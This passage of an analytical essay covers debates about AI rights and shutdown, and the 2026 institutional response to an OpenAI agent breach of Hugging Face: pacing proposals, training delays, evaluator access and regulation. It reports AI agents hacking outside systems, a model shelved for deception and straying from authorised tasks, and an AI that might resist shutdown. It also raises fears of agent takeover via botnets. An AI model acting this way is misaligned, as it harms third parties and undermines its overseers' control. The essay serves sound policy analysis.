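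Later work has tried to reconcile AI rights with the power to shut AI down. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline temporarily without permanent harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances one person's rights against another's, and that with fair procedures it could permit the shutdown of even an AI with rights. These arguments answer the legal objection better than the strategic one. An AI that expected to lose its case might still resist before the hearing, so it would need to believe that a temporary shutdown would be temporary.

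*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein by proposing that AIs own both their weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves) and the computing resources they need to exist, and that nobody may take these away. It predicts, as Hanson does, that AIs will value the arrangement partly because it protects them from one another. Such strong ownership would make the promise more believable, but would also make it harder to stop a dangerous AI by cutting off its computing power.

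These additions are legal and theoretical, and *From Conflict to Coexistence* (2025) notes that there is little formal modelling of conflict between humans and AGI. The model also depends on the AI weighing its long-term interests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were preoccupied with an imaginary scorer, so a right to own property would probably have made little difference to them.

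## How companies and governments responded in 2026

Salib and Goldstein want governments to give AI systems rights before those systems become dangerous, and MIRI wants governments to halt development before then. Both proposals depend on institutions acting in time. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, and the responses of companies and governments over the following months are some of the best evidence so far about whether institutions can act in time.

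People who expect institutions to act in time often rely on the warning-shot argument, which holds that voters, officials and executives seldom do much to avoid a danger they have never seen. A serious but survivable incident makes the danger visible, so they accept measures they would have refused before. Such an incident can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes early enough, people learn something from it that also applies to the next system, and they then do enough. The breach met at least some of these conditions, since Cotra, Haggstrom and Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, all called it a warning shot.

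### What each view would lead one to expect

People who hold the technical-difficulty view would expect companies and governments to make a real effort, but one that is much too small. Bensinger, for example, doubted that people's efforts would match the size of the problem. A verified halt agreed by the United States and China would be strong evidence against his view.

If the institutions-first view is right, the response should be firm where existing law gives a regulator powers and weak where a government relies on promises. Casper would also expect companies to prefer remedies that let them keep building.

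Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view suggests a gradual correction, in which the public gets angry, companies tighten their controls, and courts and regulators follow. If companies returned to their old practices once attention faded, that would count against the view.

A modest tightening of the rules would fit all three views. Telling the views apart requires knowing whether the new measures are binding, how much time they gain, and whether outsiders can check them.

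### The calls for a slowdown

The breach was only one of the reasons people began calling for a slowdown. On June 4, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to ask for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 9, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

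A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan reported that senior executives had signed, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The number of signatories later reached 1,386. OpenAI itself also supported the effort, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

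The signatories worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and their statement does not mention Hugging Face. They asked only for the ability to slow down later, which did not commit any of them to slowing down now. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a passage that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

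In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" in the breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every leading company to behave as if the breach had happened to it. His response is what a warning shot is supposed to produce, because the head of a rival company drew a general lesson from the breach instead of blaming OpenAI.

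Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek a global agreement. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

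### How much time has Anthropic gained?

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

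Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says this is probably a slight underestimate. The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the run may start late but produce a better model.

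A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a rule would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland: delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
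|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are longer than a single wait because each generation adds another, but shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If superintelligence were six generations away, nobody could use the newest model for a total of 84 days (six waits of 14 days), but the delay in the table is 37 days, less than half of that.

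Amodei wanted an extra year or two, so these measures are too small by his standard. Even a legally required 60-day wait would gain only about four months. If the time gained grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months for every new model. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. But a 60-day wait would gain a year only if the estimates were too low by a factor of about three.

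Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise slowing down. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes powerful AI can be built safely.

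Olle Häggström compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, although the driver needs to stop. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 rather than 50. The comparison assumes that the fog will not lift as the car moves. Amodei thinks it will, because researchers can learn what goes wrong from today's models. Slowing down helps if the extra time lets people identify the dangers before they reach them, so the disagreement is mainly about how quickly alignment research can progress.

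In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies a similar assumption in Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make matters much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even the best current practice, including Anthropic's, woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei's view of what determines the risk is close to the institutions-first position, although his remedy includes a great deal of alignment research.

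### Why would one company not simply stop?

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By their estimate, if Anthropic stopped and the rival carried on, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points.

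The reasoning is valid, but any company can use it. If OpenAI's leaders believe their own company is the safer one, neither company stops, and at least one of them is wrong. Both might prefer a joint slowdown that raised the chance to 90%, but neither can get one by acting alone. This is why Amodei asks for a law that also binds his competitors. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

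Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Someone suggested in reply that an employee would expose such a deception. That is plausible, but the public would then be relying on a whistleblower to verify a claim that an inspector could check.

OpenAI made a more visible commercial sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November,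 only a month after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

This is good evidence that a company can act on a bad test result under commercial pressure, whereas OpenAI's staff had failed to act on the alerts in June. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because OpenAI may have fixed the fault or may have produced a model that does better on the tests without being much safer. Someone who holds the technical-difficulty view would also point out that OpenAI's next model had still come out worse, months after the breach and under scrutiny from the whole industry.

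### The resignations

Political attention peaked after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, seven weeks after the disclosure. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but he wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians called for new rules and that more than 100 million people viewed the post within a day, though that figure counts views rather than people.

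Anthropic's lead researcher for alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right and that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger stayed at the company. Within days, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply. But the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). OpenAI could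 have dismissed those warnings and later shelved the model if the company changed after July, but Robinson's account casts doubt on that change.

Thompson was struck that AI leaders publish essays on the need to slow down, then go back to work on more powerful models. The prisoner's dilemma explains much of this even if no one is lying, but it does not explain why companies would neglect easy precautions, such as listening to staff who report a problem.

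Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities just because they build the technology. In his view, the industry has long set the terms of this debate, helped by a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Ball is right that working at Anthropic does not let anyone calculate the probability of extinction, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a personal judgement. But Coxon also accused the companies of racing irresponsibly, a subject on which an employee has seen more than outsiders have.

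### What can outsiders check?

In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

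This finding offers limited reassurance, because a model that is safe only because it cannot do much becomes less safe as it improves, unless alignment and monitoring improve too. Capabilities were already increasing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

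The October review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. It has since given METR much wider access. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let trusted outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

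OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Anthropic's "narrow" redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason for a company that wants to slow the race. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot judge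 whether METR chose the right one.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. But a bank supervisor represents an authority that can order changes, while METR can only publish and is there at the company's invitation. The obvious next step would be to give evaluators a legal right of entry and a regulator who could see the unredacted evidence. Amodei's proposed law would do some of this by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators and letting the government block dangerous training or deployment. Lifland supports both ideas but expects bitter disputes over which models are too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

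Even limited scrutiny has already led Anthropic to discover an incident it had overlooked for seven months. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while telling the models that they were in an isolated simulation. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to inspect. These contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

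### What Washington did

The strongest American intervention of 2026 came on June 12, before the breach became public, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on July 1. A June executive order had asked companies to give the government access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

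In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The comparison suits legislatures, but the June order shows that an executive with the right powers can stop a product almost at once. The administration gave little explanation for the order, and as of early November it was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. A secret power over AI companies, held by one administration, is a poor safeguard against the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues fear.

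After July, President Trump's position changed repeatedly. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 29 he brought the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's current name for AI). The one-page accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei described it as "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu.

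On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on November 19 that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Sacks dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves.

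Congress held hearings, including a Senate subcommittee session on "Rogue AI" on September 30, where METR's president testified about agent incidents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). Individual states have led on legislation. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that demands for restrictions are growing. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes using it to weaken companies' liability for harm, as Kapoor and Narayanan did before him.

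American antitrust law may also discourage companies from slowing down together. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

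The suit may fail, since public statements are weak evidence of a secret bargain. But companies still fear such suits, as the boards did in Critch's story. A government could remove this obstacle fairly easily by telling companies which safety agreements are lawful.

### Laws that were already on the way

Most measures with legal force began before July. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) says the law will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

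These laws would have helped only a little in July. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and a reporting deadline does not help when a company has not recognised the incident. Audits might do more, if the auditors examine how staff respond to alerts. The fines are also tiny. A million dollars is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding in September.

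The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. It had already questioned both companies about how they contain and test their models.

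The law may not cover these events. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers internal tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, Europe's rules have the same gap that Kapoor and Narayanan found in their own argument, because the rules protect the public from products and the July agents were not a product.

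International agreements have been weaker still. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments would need something like it to manage any agreement that limited what anyone builds, though the hotline itself would set no such limits.

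### Was the response adequate?

MIRI wants an international halt, and nothing in 2026 came close to one. Lifland wants a pause followed by years of slower development, which has not happened either. Cotra considers relying on securing test environments a "losing battle" and thinks the world needs rules that are enforced "uniformly and fairly". But companies in California, New York and Europe face different rules, and the main national agreement in the United States is voluntary.

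The record looks better to people who want institutions to improve step by step. Within five months of the breach, two of the leading companies had given evaluators access. One of them had also shelved a product because of alignment tests, and the other had delayed a training run. European regulators were preparing to use new powers. Casper could count the evaluators' access as progress on transparency, and Kapoor and Narayanan could count the stricter controls as the correction they expected. All three could fairly complain that companies still decide how much the public learns.

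Institutions did adapt, but mainly where a company or government could act alone and without giving up much. They achieved very little that required rivals to restrain one another. This is evidence against the view that a warning shot would pass unnoticed. It also fits Bensinger's forecast well, although a forecast of "some response, but not enough" was always likely to come true, and the events are almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would be as hard to align as he thinks. The institutions-first view gains the most support, because the binding measures came largely from laws that legislators had begun writing before the breach. Warning shots seem to have more effect where officials already have powers to use.

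It is too early to conclude that a worse incident would produce an equally limited response. The Hugging Face breach was a weak argument for a ban by the criteria of Cappelen and colleagues, since it did little damage and had an obvious fix. A larger incident might persuade governments to do far more, but waiting for one is dangerous.

Some firmer evidence will come in January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, a new Congress meets, and Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if they are not.
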